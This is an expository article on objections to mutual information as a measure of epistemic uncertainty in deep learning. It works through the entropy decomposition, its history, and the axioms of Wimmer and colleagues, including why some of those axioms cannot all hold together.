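# Objections to mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning

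## How did mutual information become the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty?

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, which remains even when the probabilities are known exactly. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning is mutual information, a quantity from information theory that grows when several plausible versions of a model give different predictions for the same input. Researchers have disputed this use since 2022.

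A coin shows the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and seen heads in about half of them gives heads a probability of one half on the next toss, and more tosses will not improve that forecast. Someone handed a bent coin for the first time may give the same forecast because they have no reason to favour either side, but a few hundred tosses might improve it by showing that the coin lands heads four times in five.

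### First-order and second-order distributions

A first-order distribution is one set of label probabilities, such as a single network's output for a single input. It cannot distinguish the two coins, since both get (0.5, 0.5). A second-order distribution is a distribution over first-order distributions, so it can represent uncertainty about which probabilities are right. For the well-tested coin it has a narrow peak around one half, and for the bent coin it spreads over most of the range from 0 to 1. An ordinary network has one setting of its weights and so produces only one first-order distribution per input. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, therefore assign such a learner an epistemic uncertainty of zero, however little data it had.

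Bayesian inference is the textbook way to get a second-order distribution. The modeller places a prior over the network's weights and updates it on the training data to get a posterior. Each setting of the weights gives one first-order distribution for a given input, so the posterior over weights determines a second-order distribution over predictions. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it.

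A deep ensemble achieves something similar with a cruder method. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommended training about five networks on the same full dataset, each with different random starting weights and a different random ordering of the examples, and then averaging their predictions. Training each network on a different resample of the data, as was customary with earlier ensembles, gave worse results. They presented the method as a non-Bayesian alternative, but most later work treats the networks' predictions as equally weighted draws from a second-order distribution.

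### The entropy decomposition

Write Y for the unknown label and p(y) for the probability of label y. The Shannon entropy of Y is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log p(y),

with the sum running over all labels. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits and natural logarithms give it in nats; one nat is 1.443 bits. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability. It is largest when all labels are equally likely, which for two labels means 1 bit.

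Now let Θ be the first-order distribution, itself a random quantity because the model has not settled on one, and let Q be the second-order distribution from which it comes. The model's final prediction is the average p(y) = E[p(y|Θ)], where E stands for the average over Q. The entropy of that averaged prediction, H(Y), is the total uncertainty. If somebody revealed the true Θ, some uncertainty about the label would usually remain, namely the entropy of that particular first-order distribution. Since nobody reveals it, one averages this remainder over Q. The result is the conditional entropy H(Y|Θ), which serves as the aleatoric part. What is left over is the mutual information,

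I(Y;Θ) = H(Y) − H(Y|Θ),

and it serves as the epistemic part.

The same quantity has a second form that shows more plainly why people connect it with disagreement. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

It is zero when p and q are the same and positive otherwise. Take the divergence of each first-order distribution from the mean prediction and average it over Q:

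E[Σ p(y|Θ) log p(y|Θ)] − E[Σ p(y|Θ) log p(y)].

The left-hand term is −H(Y|Θ), by the definition of conditional entropy. In the right-hand term log p(y) does not depend on Θ, so the averaging acts only on p(y|Θ) and turns it into p(y). With its minus sign that term becomes −Σ p(y) log p(y), which is H(Y). The average divergence is therefore H(Y) − H(Y|Θ), the mutual information again, and rearranging gives the decomposition

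H(Y) = H(Y|Θ) + I(Y;Θ).

Mutual information is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when all the predictions that Q gives weight to are identical. It also cannot exceed the total uncertainty, because conditional entropy is never negative.

With an ensemble of M networks, averages over the M members replace averages over Q. If pₘ is the prediction of network m and p̄ is the mean prediction, the estimate is

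I ≈ H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) = (1/M) Σ D(pₘ‖p̄),

which information theorists know as the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used nearly the same expression to pick out training images on which their networks disagreed. Their "disagreement" sums the divergences without dividing by M, so for a five-member ensemble it is five times the mutual information.

Suppose two networks each assign probabilities to two labels, and one returns (0.9, 0.1) while the other returns (0.1, 0.9). The mean prediction is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each network's prediction has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, so their average is the same. Mutual information is the entropy of the mean prediction minus this average, or 0.531 bits. The divergence form gives the same value, since 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.531 bits for either network. If both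 networks instead return (0.5, 0.5), the mean prediction is unchanged, but the full 1 bit counts as aleatoric.

| Predictions of the two networks | Total uncertainty (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The algebra takes Q as given and holds for any second-order distribution, even an unreasonable one. Three questions remain separate: whether the formula is a good measure of epistemic uncertainty, whether Q is a reasonable state of belief given the data, and whether five networks come close to computing the formula for that Q.

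### From choosing experiments to scoring predictions

The formula is much older than its use in deep learning. The statistician Dennis Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Claude Shannon's work on information to experimental design. An experimenter begins with a prior distribution over unknown parameters, and the value of an experiment is the information it is expected to provide about them. Lindley meant this for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Statisticians still call it Lindley's measure, and Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, list optimal designs among its many uses.

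MacKay (1992) brought the idea into machine learning with *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*. MacKay derived three criteria by which a learning algorithm can choose an informative next measurement, depending on what one wants information about. All three assume that the hypothesis space is correct, meaning that some setting of the model's parameters describes the world, and MacKay warned that this assumption "may prove to be their main weakness". The neuroscientist and statistician Paninski later started from the same objective to design experiments, and found versions of it in statistics, computer vision and machine learning.

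The form that deep learning inherited comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Active learning is the practice of letting an algorithm pick which unlabelled examples a person should label next. The natural target is the expected information gain about the parameters, that is, the entropy of the posterior now minus its expected entropy after one more label. Computing it that way is painful. The posterior often has a great many dimensions, its entropy is usually intractable, and one would have to update it afresh for every candidate input and every label the input might receive. Houlsby and colleagues got round this with the symmetry of mutual information: what the label tells about the parameters equals what the parameters tell about the label. The same number is therefore the entropy of the averaged prediction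 minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, and computing that takes only one posterior and a few entropies of label distributions. (It makes no difference whether Θ stands for the parameters or for the label probabilities they produce, since the parameters affect the label only through those probabilities.)

An input scores high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but individual parameter settings give confident predictions, which can only happen if those predictions disagree. The method is therefore called Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian process classifiers, which place a probability distribution directly on functions, rather than with neural networks, but they already described the score as separating a model's uncertainty from noise in the observations. In classification, the rival method of requesting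 the label with the highest total entropy can keep querying points near the decision boundary or in noisy regions without learning much.

Neural networks lacked a second-order distribution that took little compute to obtain. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) supplied one in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, and they showed that it can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. The user leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random subset of units and gives a slightly different prediction, and these predictions stand in for draws from the posterior.

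Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) combined the two ideas in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*. They trained a small network on 20 labelled handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, then used a score to choose ten more images at a time. Reaching 5% test error took 335 acquired images with BALD and 835 with random choice. Isolating epistemic uncertainty can't account for all of this large reduction, because total entropy needed only 355 images, and the variation ratio, which is one minus the probability of the most likely label, needed only 295. MNIST digits are mostly unambiguous, so there may have been little aleatoric uncertainty to remove from the score.

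The field's vocabulary owes more to *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017), which made the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" familiar in computer vision. Later authors sometimes cite it for the entropy decomposition, but it does not use mutual information. Kendall and Gal measured epistemic uncertainty as the variance of the predicted depth in one task and of the network's raw scores, before their conversion to probabilities, in the other. Their experiment nonetheless set the expectation that any epistemic score should fall with more training data and rise on unfamiliar inputs. They trained a depth-estimation network on a quarter, a half and all of Make3D, a set of outdoor scenes with laser-measured depths. Average epistemic variance on the test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while aleatoric variance stayed close to 0.5.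 On indoor images from another dataset, the fully trained network's epistemic variance rose to 4.87.

They concluded that epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data and grows on unfamiliar inputs, and that aleatoric uncertainty does neither. Their figures for labelling the pixels of street scenes fit this conclusion less well. When the network trained on street scenes was tested on indoor images, its epistemic variance rose more than eightfold, but its aleatoric entropy also more than doubled.

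Mutual information became an explicit measure of epistemic uncertainty in work on Bayesian neural networks with an extra random input, which lets them represent complicated noise. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (2017) presented the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty as arising naturally from active learning. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues then gave the version most people cite in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). They defined the epistemic part as total entropy minus expected entropy, described it as the part that more data can reduce, and showed that it equals the expected information gain in MacKay's framework. They also gave a parallel split of the variance. They worked on regression and so used differential entropy, but the argument also applies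 to classification.

Depeweg and colleagues' tests were small and mostly encouraging. On a noisy curve with 750 points, concentrated at the centre and the edges, mutual information peaked where data were sparse and total entropy did not. In a simulated control problem, mutual information was highest in a corner where the dynamics were harder to learn, rather than in the region with the least data, so it reflected more than the local density of data. They also used each score to choose training data over 150 rounds. On the control problem, the model's average log-likelihood on test data, where higher is better, was 1.18 with mutual information and 0.57 with total entropy. On the noisy curve, it was −1.79 with mutual information and −1.92 with total entropy. On a third task, where the two scores behaved alike, the results did not clearly differ.

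Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, said explicitly that a classifier's mutual information "is a measurement of the model's *epistemic* uncertainty". They reasoned that the more an input's label would teach us about the parameters, the less well determined the parameters are at that input. They wanted to detect adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them with confidence. They supposed that such images lie outside the region that natural images occupy, so both their total entropy and their mutual information should be higher. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 should raise only the total entropy, so a detector that uses mutual information would not flag it.

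Smith and Gal also explained why a popular shortcut, the variance of the predicted probabilities, had worked about as well as mutual information. The variance is the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information. For the networks that return (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the variances of the two label probabilities add up to 0.32, while the mutual information is 0.368 nats. Smith and Gal pointed out that, because mutual information cannot exceed total entropy, an attack that makes the averaged prediction very confident also lowers the epistemic score.

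### What users expect of the score

By 2022 the decomposition had "broad consensus" behind it, according to Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, and had applications from driving to medical diagnosis. They also noted that BALD used mutual information to reduce uncertainty about the parameters, whereas later users take it as the uncertainty of a prediction about the label.

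Users expect mutual information to measure ignorance, giving a high score when a model has learned little about an input, whether or not the label itself is noisy. Shaker and Hüllermeier argue that if several hypotheses are all fairly probable and lead to quite different predictions, the learner evidently hasn't identified the right one. Users also treat the score as a forecast of how much uncertainty more data would remove, which is how Depeweg and colleagues introduced it. This makes it appealing to anyone deciding whether to pay for more labels. Finally, they want a warning on out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data, so that a system can hand the case to a person instead of acting on a confident guess. Kendall and Gal wanted this for safety-critical systems, and cited a fatal 2016 crash in which a car's driver-assistance system mistook the white side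 of a trailer for bright sky.

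## Does mutual information behave as a measure of ignorance should?

Wimmer and colleagues proposed six axioms that they thought any reasonable measures of uncertainty should satisfy. They checked the entropy decomposition against these axioms and concluded that mutual information violates three. Two of the violations are real, but the third rests on a mistake that several of the same researchers later corrected. The list is also flawed, because no measure of epistemic uncertainty can satisfy all six axioms in their strict form.

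The paper first appeared in 2022, and Wimmer and colleagues published it at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) in 2023. In *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions*, Goring, Paoletti and colleagues (2026) credit Wimmer and colleagues' paper with starting the axiomatic study of uncertainty measures in machine learning. Later authors have reused the list with small changes.

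### The six axioms

The axioms apply to any measures of total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, whether or not they use entropy. TU(Q), AU(Q) and EU(Q) are the values of these three measures for a second-order distribution Q. As before, Θ is a first-order distribution drawn from Q, and Θ′ is one drawn from another second-order distribution Q′.

Some of the axioms compare Q with an altered version of itself. A mean-preserving spread adds noise that averages to zero (Θ′ = Θ + Z with E[Z|Θ] = 0). For example, a learner that put all its belief on a 0.7 probability of heads might now divide that belief equally between 0.6 and 0.8. A location shift adds the same constant z to every first-order distribution (Θ′ = Θ + z), which moves Q without changing its shape. A centre-shift is a location shift towards the point where all labels are equally likely.

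| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | No uncertainty is negative. | TU(Q), AU(Q), EU(Q) ≥ 0 |
| A1 | Epistemic uncertainty is zero when Q puts all its weight on one first-order distribution. | EU(Q) = 0 if Q is a point mass |
| A2 | Epistemic and total uncertainty are highest when Q is uniform over all first-order distributions. | EU(Q) ≤ EU(uniform) and TU(Q) ≤ TU(uniform) for every Q |
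| A3 | A mean-preserving spread does not lower epistemic or total uncertainty (weak version), or it raises both (strict version). | EU(Q′) ≥ EU(Q), or EU(Q′) > EU(Q); likewise for TU |
| A4 | A centre-shift does not lower aleatoric or total uncertainty (weak version), or it raises both (strict version). | AU(Q′) ≥ AU(Q), or AU(Q′) > AU(Q); likewise for TU |
| A5 | A location shift leaves epistemic uncertainty unchanged. | EU(Q′) = EU(Q) |

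Mutual information satisfies A0 and A1, because it is never negative and is zero when all the predictions agree. A4 does not involve epistemic uncertainty. The dispute is therefore about A2, A3 and A5.

Wimmer and colleagues offered little argument for the list beyond its plausibility, and their conference slides call the axioms "desired formal properties". Sale, Hofman and colleagues, mostly the same authors, give the fullest defence in a later paper, *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). They base A3 on the role of dispersion in statistics, where a wider distribution means more uncertainty, and A5 on the idea that epistemic uncertainty should depend on how spread out the learner's beliefs are and not on where they lie.

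All the counterexamples use two labels, because a failure in that case shows that an axiom does not hold in general. A first-order distribution is then described by one number, θ, the probability of the positive label, and Q is a distribution over [0, 1].

### Complete ignorance and complete conflict

Suppose that Q is uniform on [0, 1], the textbook way to represent knowing nothing about a coin. The average of θ is one half, so total uncertainty is 1 bit. The entropy of a flip with known θ, averaged over the interval, is 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.72 bits. That leaves 0.28 bits of mutual information. Almost three quarters of the uncertainty would thus count as chance, even though the learner has seen no data.

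Now suppose that Q puts half its weight on θ = 0 and half on θ = 1. The learner is sure that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but does not know which. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, and all of it counts as mutual information, as it does when two networks are each certain of a different label. This is the most mutual information possible with two labels.

| Second-order distribution Q | Average θ | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
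|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on [0, 1] | 0.50 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Uniform on [0.3, 0.7] | 0.50 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.039 |
| Uniform on [0.45, 0.85] | 0.65 | 0.934 | 0.891 | 0.043 |
| Uniform on [0.6, 1] | 0.80 | 0.722 | 0.654 | 0.068 |

This proves the paper's Proposition 2, that mutual information violates A2. The gap widens as the number of labels grows. With K labels and Q uniform over all first-order distributions, the average entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K nats, and mutual information is ln K minus that sum. For ten labels, mutual information is 0.54 bits, out of a possible 3.32. It never exceeds 0.61 bits for any number of labels, while the maximum, log₂ K, grows without limit. For an image classifier with a thousand labels and a uniform Q, mutual information would be about 6% of its maximum.

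Wimmer and colleagues concluded that mutual information is "more a measure of divergence or conflict than of ignorance". It is the average divergence of the individual predictions from their mean, so it is large only if many of them lie far from that mean. When Q is split evenly between 0 and 1, every prediction diverges from the mean of one half by a full bit, whereas a uniform Q has 37% of its weight between about 0.32 and 0.68, where the divergence is less than 0.1 bits.

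Whether this is a fault depends on what the learner is supposed to be ignorant of. Wimmer and colleagues mean ignorance about θ. By that standard, a learner that knows a coin has two identical sides already knows a great deal, and can learn the rest from a single toss. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the values are correct in information-theoretic terms, since one label determines θ completely in this case. But they do not think this learner should score higher than one that knows nothing about θ.

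Ignorance about the label gives the opposite ranking. The person with the two-sided coin cannot predict the next toss at all, but only because they don't know which coin they have. Someone with a uniform Q would usually still be unsure of the next toss even after learning θ exactly. If epistemic uncertainty is the part of the uncertainty about the label that comes from not knowing θ, the two-sided coin should score higher. Sale and colleagues (2024) move partway towards this view by adding an axiom, A6, which requires aleatoric uncertainty to be zero whenever Q only mixes predictions that are each certain of one label. If aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty add up to the total, the whole bit in the coin example must then be epistemic.

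Not everyone accepts the contrast between conflict and ignorance. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) interprets strong disagreement within a credal set, which is a set of candidate distributions without weights, as ignorance about the truth. Its proposed measure is the largest discrepancy between any two members of the set. Because the score depends only on the two members that differ most, a set containing just θ = 0 and θ = 1 gets the same score as the whole interval from 0 to 1.

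### Moving a belief without widening it

Proposition 3 concerns A5. Wimmer and colleagues compared the uniform distributions on [0.3, 0.7] and [0.45, 0.85]. Both intervals have length 0.4, so the learner has narrowed θ down equally well, and A5 requires equal scores. The paper prints 0.04 bits for the first and 0.08 bits for the second, which would mean that shifting the interval doubles epistemic uncertainty.

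The second figure is wrong. On [0.45, 0.85] the average θ is 0.65, which has an entropy of 0.934 bits, and the average entropy over the interval is 0.891 bits. The difference is 0.043 bits, compared with 0.039 bits for [0.3, 0.7]. The proposition is still true because the two scores differ, but the shift raises the measure by about 11% rather than doubling it.

The violations are larger nearer the ends of the scale. Moving the same interval to [0.6, 1] raises mutual information to 0.068 bits, 73% above its value in the centre. If Q consists of two equally weighted hypotheses 0.2 apart, mutual information is 0.029 bits when they are at 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.108 bits when they are at 0.8 and 1.

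Wimmer and colleagues were also troubled by the direction of the change. They thought that if location matters at all, beliefs near one half should count as more uncertain. Total and aleatoric uncertainty follow that pattern, but mutual information reverses it. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*, an earlier preprint by Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023), explains why a measure should satisfy A5. A score that does so depends only on how much the learner knows, not on how random the learner believes the outcome to be.

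There is a case for letting location matter. In medicine, the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance of a serious disease can be far more important than the difference between 45% and 55%, although both gaps are ten percentage points. Toure and Stephens (2026) defend the violation of A5 on similar grounds in *Not Just How Much, But Where*. Variance satisfies A5, but the variance of a probability with mean μ cannot exceed μ(1 − μ), so it almost vanishes for rare classes. For a class with an average probability of 1%, it is at most 0.0099, however much the model's predictions disagree. Toure and Stephens approximate mutual information by dividing each class's variance by twice its mean probability and summing the results. The division violates A5, but it also keeps disagreement about rare classes visible. They test their measure on the grading of diabetic eye disease, where a patient can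 go blind if a severe case is missed.

### Does widening a belief lower the score?

Proposition 4, which states that mutual information violates A3, is false. A short proof shows that when a learner becomes less sure of θ, in the sense of a mean-preserving spread, its epistemic score must rise. If the proposition were true, it would be the most damaging of the four.

Treating Θ as the vector of label probabilities, write mutual information as

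I(Y;Θ) = H(E[Θ]) − E[H(Θ)].

Now replace Θ with Θ′ = Θ + Z, where the noise Z averages to zero for every value of Θ.

1. The noise does not move the average prediction, so E[Θ′] = E[Θ] and the first term stays the same.
2. Entropy is strictly concave, which means that the average entropy of several different distributions is less than the entropy of their average. For each value of Θ, the noise scatters one prediction over several that average to it. Hence E[H(Θ + Z)|Θ] ≤ H(Θ), and the inequality is strict wherever the noise is not zero.
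3. Averaging over Q gives E[H(Θ′)] < E[H(Θ)]. The second term falls, so mutual information rises.

Step 2 is Jensen's inequality applied to negative entropy, which is convex. For example, if Q puts half its weight at θ = 0.3 and half at θ = 0.7, mutual information is 0.119 bits. Moving each hypothesis up or down by 0.2 with equal probability puts a quarter of the weight at 0.1, half at 0.5 and a quarter at 0.9. The average of θ is still 0.5, but mutual information rises to 0.266 bits.

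The example printed under Proposition 4 does not contradict this. It goes from a distribution with half its weight at 0.45 and half at 0.95 to the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. This is not a mean-preserving spread, because the average of θ moves from 0.7 to 0.5. Mutual information also rises, from 0.242 to 0.279 bits, as A3 requires. Wimmer and colleagues present the example as a violation, although they write that the score "gets higher rather than lower".

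The example may contain a misprint. If 0.45 should be 0.05, the two averages agree, and mutual information falls from 0.714 to 0.279 bits. But then the uniform distribution has the smaller variance (0.083 against 0.2025), so it cannot be a mean-preserving spread of the other, because such a spread never reduces the variance. The paper's supplement has experimental details and further results but no proofs, so it does not show whether 0.45 is a misprint. The conference slides give "paradoxical" examples for A2 and A5 but none for A3.

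Taken literally, the paper's definition of a mean-preserving spread makes the proposition true but trivial. It allows the noise to be zero, so every distribution is a spread of itself and no measure could satisfy strict A3. Sale and colleagues corrected the definition in both 2023 and 2024 by requiring the noise to have positive variance for at least one label.

Four of the original paper's five authors, including Wimmer, also corrected the claim in the 2023 preprint. They write in a footnote that the alleged violation "seems to be incorrect", and in an appendix they use Jensen's inequality to prove that mutual information satisfies the weak version of A3. The 2024 paper proves the strict version. Proposition 4 is therefore false, but Toure and Stephens repeat it without a proof. They count satisfying A3 as an advantage of their approximation over exact mutual information, although both satisfy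 it.

Proposition 1, which applies A3 to total uncertainty, is correct. Total entropy depends on Q only through its average, so a mean-preserving spread does not change it. The spread raises epistemic uncertainty and lowers aleatoric uncertainty by the same amount. Total uncertainty therefore satisfies the weak version of A3 but not the strict version. The 2024 paper lists strict A3 among the axioms that entropy-based measures satisfy, but its own proof shows that the total stays the same.

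Wimmer and colleagues regard this as a loss of information, because a learner that supposedly knows nothing has the same total uncertainty as one that knows the coin has two identical sides. They acknowledge the reply that both learners are equally uncertain about the next toss. If total uncertainty means uncertainty about the label, as its definition implies, Proposition 1 is a weak objection.

### Why the axioms cannot all hold

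Wimmer and colleagues' intuition behind Proposition 4 is that epistemic uncertainty should grow when belief spreads over a larger range, "such that more hypotheses are deemed likely". Going from two hypotheses, θ = 0 and θ = 1, to the whole interval between them adds hypotheses, and mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.28. Under the mean-preserving spread criterion, however, the two-hypothesis distribution is the more spread out, even though it contains fewer hypotheses.

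Suppose we draw θ from the uniform distribution on [0, 1] and toss a coin that lands heads with probability θ. We then replace θ with 1 if the coin lands heads and with 0 if it lands tails. For any given θ, the new value averages θ × 1 + (1 − θ) × 0 = θ, so the replacement only adds noise with a mean of zero. Over all draws, the new value is 0 half the time and 1 half the time. This two-point distribution is therefore a mean-preserving spread of the uniform one.

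Strict A3 then requires the two-point distribution to have more epistemic uncertainty than the uniform distribution, but A2 requires the uniform distribution to have the maximum. No measure can satisfy both, whether it uses entropy, variance or anything else. The same argument works for any number of labels if one replaces each first-order distribution with certainty about a label drawn from it.

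The weak version of A3 avoids the contradiction, but a measure that satisfies both A2 and weak A3 must give the uniform and the two-point distributions the same score. Wimmer and colleagues found it counterintuitive that total entropy scores these two distributions equally.

Any measure that satisfies strict A3 therefore violates A2, so the violation is not a weakness specific to mutual information. The variance, for example, satisfies strict A3, and Sale and colleagues (2023) found that it violates A2. They described A2 as hard to satisfy in general and "not without controversy", but did not mention its conflict with A3.

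The two axioms formalise different ideas of what it means to know little. Under A3, a learner's uncertainty grows as the predictions it considers plausible move further apart. Under A2, uncertainty is greatest when the learner gives equal weight to every possible prediction. Someone who cares most about the second idea can abandon strict A3 and measure the breadth of Q. Goring and colleagues do something similar by using the size of the region in which Q concentrates, which on a bounded range is greatest for a uniform distribution.

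### Do the axioms amount to a choice of loss?

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, object to the method itself. In their view an uncertainty measure is not something to define first and then defend with axioms, because it follows from earlier choices of a model and a loss. They consider strictly proper losses, for which a forecaster does best on average by reporting its true beliefs and does worse by reporting anything else. Each such loss comes with a strictly convex function φ and yields a measure of disagreement,

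V(Q) = E[φ(Θ)] − φ(E[Θ]).

V is mutual information if φ is negative entropy, and the variance if φ is the square of θ. An axiom therefore restricts which loss the modeller may use.

Alamri and colleagues prove that V satisfies A5, meaning it stays the same under every shift, if and only if φ is quadratic. Anyone who insists on A5 has in effect chosen squared error as the loss, perhaps without meaning to. With two labels, a quadratic φ limits the penalty for giving some probability to an outcome that almost never occurs, whereas under logarithmic loss, which leads to mutual information, the penalty has no limit. A modeller who wants the unlimited penalty must accept a measure that depends on location.

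Their formula also implies that no strictly proper loss yields a measure of disagreement that satisfies A2, so A2 cannot be used to choose among these losses. The proof that mutual information satisfies strict A3 used only the strict convexity of negative entropy, so it works for every φ in the family. Strict A3 is incompatible with A2, so every measure in the family violates A2.

This reply is convincing against anyone who treats A5 as a neutral test. Goring and colleagues make a related complaint about Bülte and colleagues' version of the axioms for regression, which ranks distributions by their variance. They argue that this ranking practically guarantees that measures based on variance will pass.

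The reply is weaker against someone who thinks that ignorance is more than expected loss. Because no proper loss satisfies A2, that person has a reason to look for a measure that isn't derived from one. Alamri and colleagues can show what one must give up to satisfy each axiom, but they assume that a measure of ignorance should come from a loss.

### Can a uniform distribution express ignorance?

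A2 is convincing only if the uniform distribution represents a learner that knows nothing. Wimmer and colleagues give the usual justifications, Laplace's principle of indifference (treat possibilities as equally probable if there is no reason to prefer any of them) and the principle of maximum entropy. An old difficulty is that a distribution can be uniform on one scale and far from uniform on another.

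Suppose a learner describes the coin by its log-odds, ln[θ/(1 − θ)], as many statistical models do. Knowing nothing, it spreads its belief evenly over log-odds from −10 to 10. Most of this range corresponds to values of θ very close to 0 or 1, so mutual information is 0.76 bits rather than 0.28. If the range grows without limit, the learner's belief approaches the two-point distribution, and mutual information approaches 1 bit. Under A2, the learner that is indifferent about θ would be maximally ignorant and the learner that is indifferent about log-odds would be less ignorant, but nothing in A2 justifies favouring one scale over the other.

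Philosophers call this kind of difficulty Bertrand's paradox, after problems in which several natural ways of spreading probability evenly give different answers. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) answers Shackel's objection that the paradox returns for second-order distributions, which would then require a third level, a fourth, and so on. It argues that this regress never starts, because all second-order distributions that give equivalent possibilities equal weight have the same average, and only the average matters.

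That may justify a forecast of one half for an unknown coin, but it does not support A2. The uniform distribution on θ, the even spread over log-odds and the two-point distribution all have an average of one half, but their mutual information is 0.28, 0.76 and 1 bit respectively. Justifying A2 requires a reason to single out one shape of Q, which an argument from the average cannot provide.

*Axioms for the Measure of Evidence* (2025) defends the uniform distribution more directly. It argues that complete ignorance exists at least as a mathematical object, like zero or the empty set, in reply to some critics who have held that nobody is ever completely ignorant. It proposes that the only challenge in assigning probabilities is to specify the set of possibilities and then calculate how much of its "volume" a proposition takes up. For the coin, though, specifying the possibilities includes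 deciding whether to measure volume in θ or in log-odds, and the paper lists multiple parameters among the obstacles to its approach.

Wimmer and colleagues raise a different doubt at the end of their paper. Someone tosses every coin in a box thousands of times and finds that the biases are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A person who knows this and draws a coin from the box has good reason to adopt a uniform Q. A person who knows nothing about where a coin came from may also adopt a uniform Q, but only for lack of a better choice. The two distributions are identical, so every measure computed from Q gives both people the same score. For the first person, 0.72 bits is a well-founded estimate of how much uncertainty about a toss will remain once they know the coin's bias, but for the second it is an average over possibilities they know nothing about.

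A Bayesian can answer that both people should accept the same bets on the next toss and learn from its result in the same way, so there is no difference for a probability to capture. Critics of this answer, including Dubois, Prade and Smets (cited by Wimmer and colleagues), prefer richer representations of partial knowledge, such as credal sets. If they are right, A2 is the wrong complaint about mutual information, because the uniform distribution never represented ignorance. Their objection applies to second-order distributions in general, so replacing mutual information with another function of Q would not answer it.

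## Can total uncertainty be split into two parts that add up?

Conditional entropy and mutual information add up to the total entropy for every second-order distribution, but Wimmer and colleagues dispute what the two terms measure. They argue that conditional entropy is an unreliable estimate of the noise in the label while the learner is ignorant, and that ideal measures of noise and ignorance might not add up. Later experiments mostly found that trained networks separate noise from ignorance poorly. Critics most often cite a high correlation between the two terms, but this is weaker evidence than it appears.

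### The aleatoric part is an average over beliefs

Every input has a true label distribution θ*, and the true noise in its label is the entropy H(θ*). Conditional entropy averages H(θ) over the learner's beliefs Q, so it is usually wrong when those beliefs are wrong. Wimmer and colleagues point out that conditional entropy is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true noise.

The 0.72 bits that a uniform Q gives for a coin, for example, are too high for a coin with two heads, which has no noise, and too low for a fair coin, which has 1 bit. Ten tosses move the estimate in opposite directions:

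| Coin | Tosses seen | Total (bits) | Conditional entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) | True noise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | None | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 | 0 or 1 |
| Two heads | 10 heads | 0.414 | 0.363 | 0.051 | 0 |
| Fair | 5 heads, 5 tails | 1 | 0.942 | 0.058 | 1 |

Neither coin changed, but the aleatoric estimate halved for one and rose by almost a third for the other. A Bayesian learner cannot predict which will happen. Averaged over all the data it might see next, its conditional entropy after the update equals the current value. The conditional entropy is therefore a reasonable best guess of the noise given Q, but it measures the noise only once the learner has enough data to know θ*.

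Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, give this dependence as one reason why nobody can split the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. They also cite statisticians who found that the prediction interval of a linear model does not separate into a noise part and an estimation part that add up. To see why in a simpler case, suppose someone measures the same quantity n times with an instrument whose noise has variance σ², and then predicts the next reading. With a flat prior and a known σ, the variance of the prediction is σ² + σ²/n. If σ is 2 and n is 4, the two parts have standard deviations of 2 and 1, but the prediction has a standard deviation of 2.24 rather than 3. Interval widths are proportional to standard deviations, so they do not add up even though the variances do. This objection therefore depends on whether uncertainty is measured by interval width or by variance.

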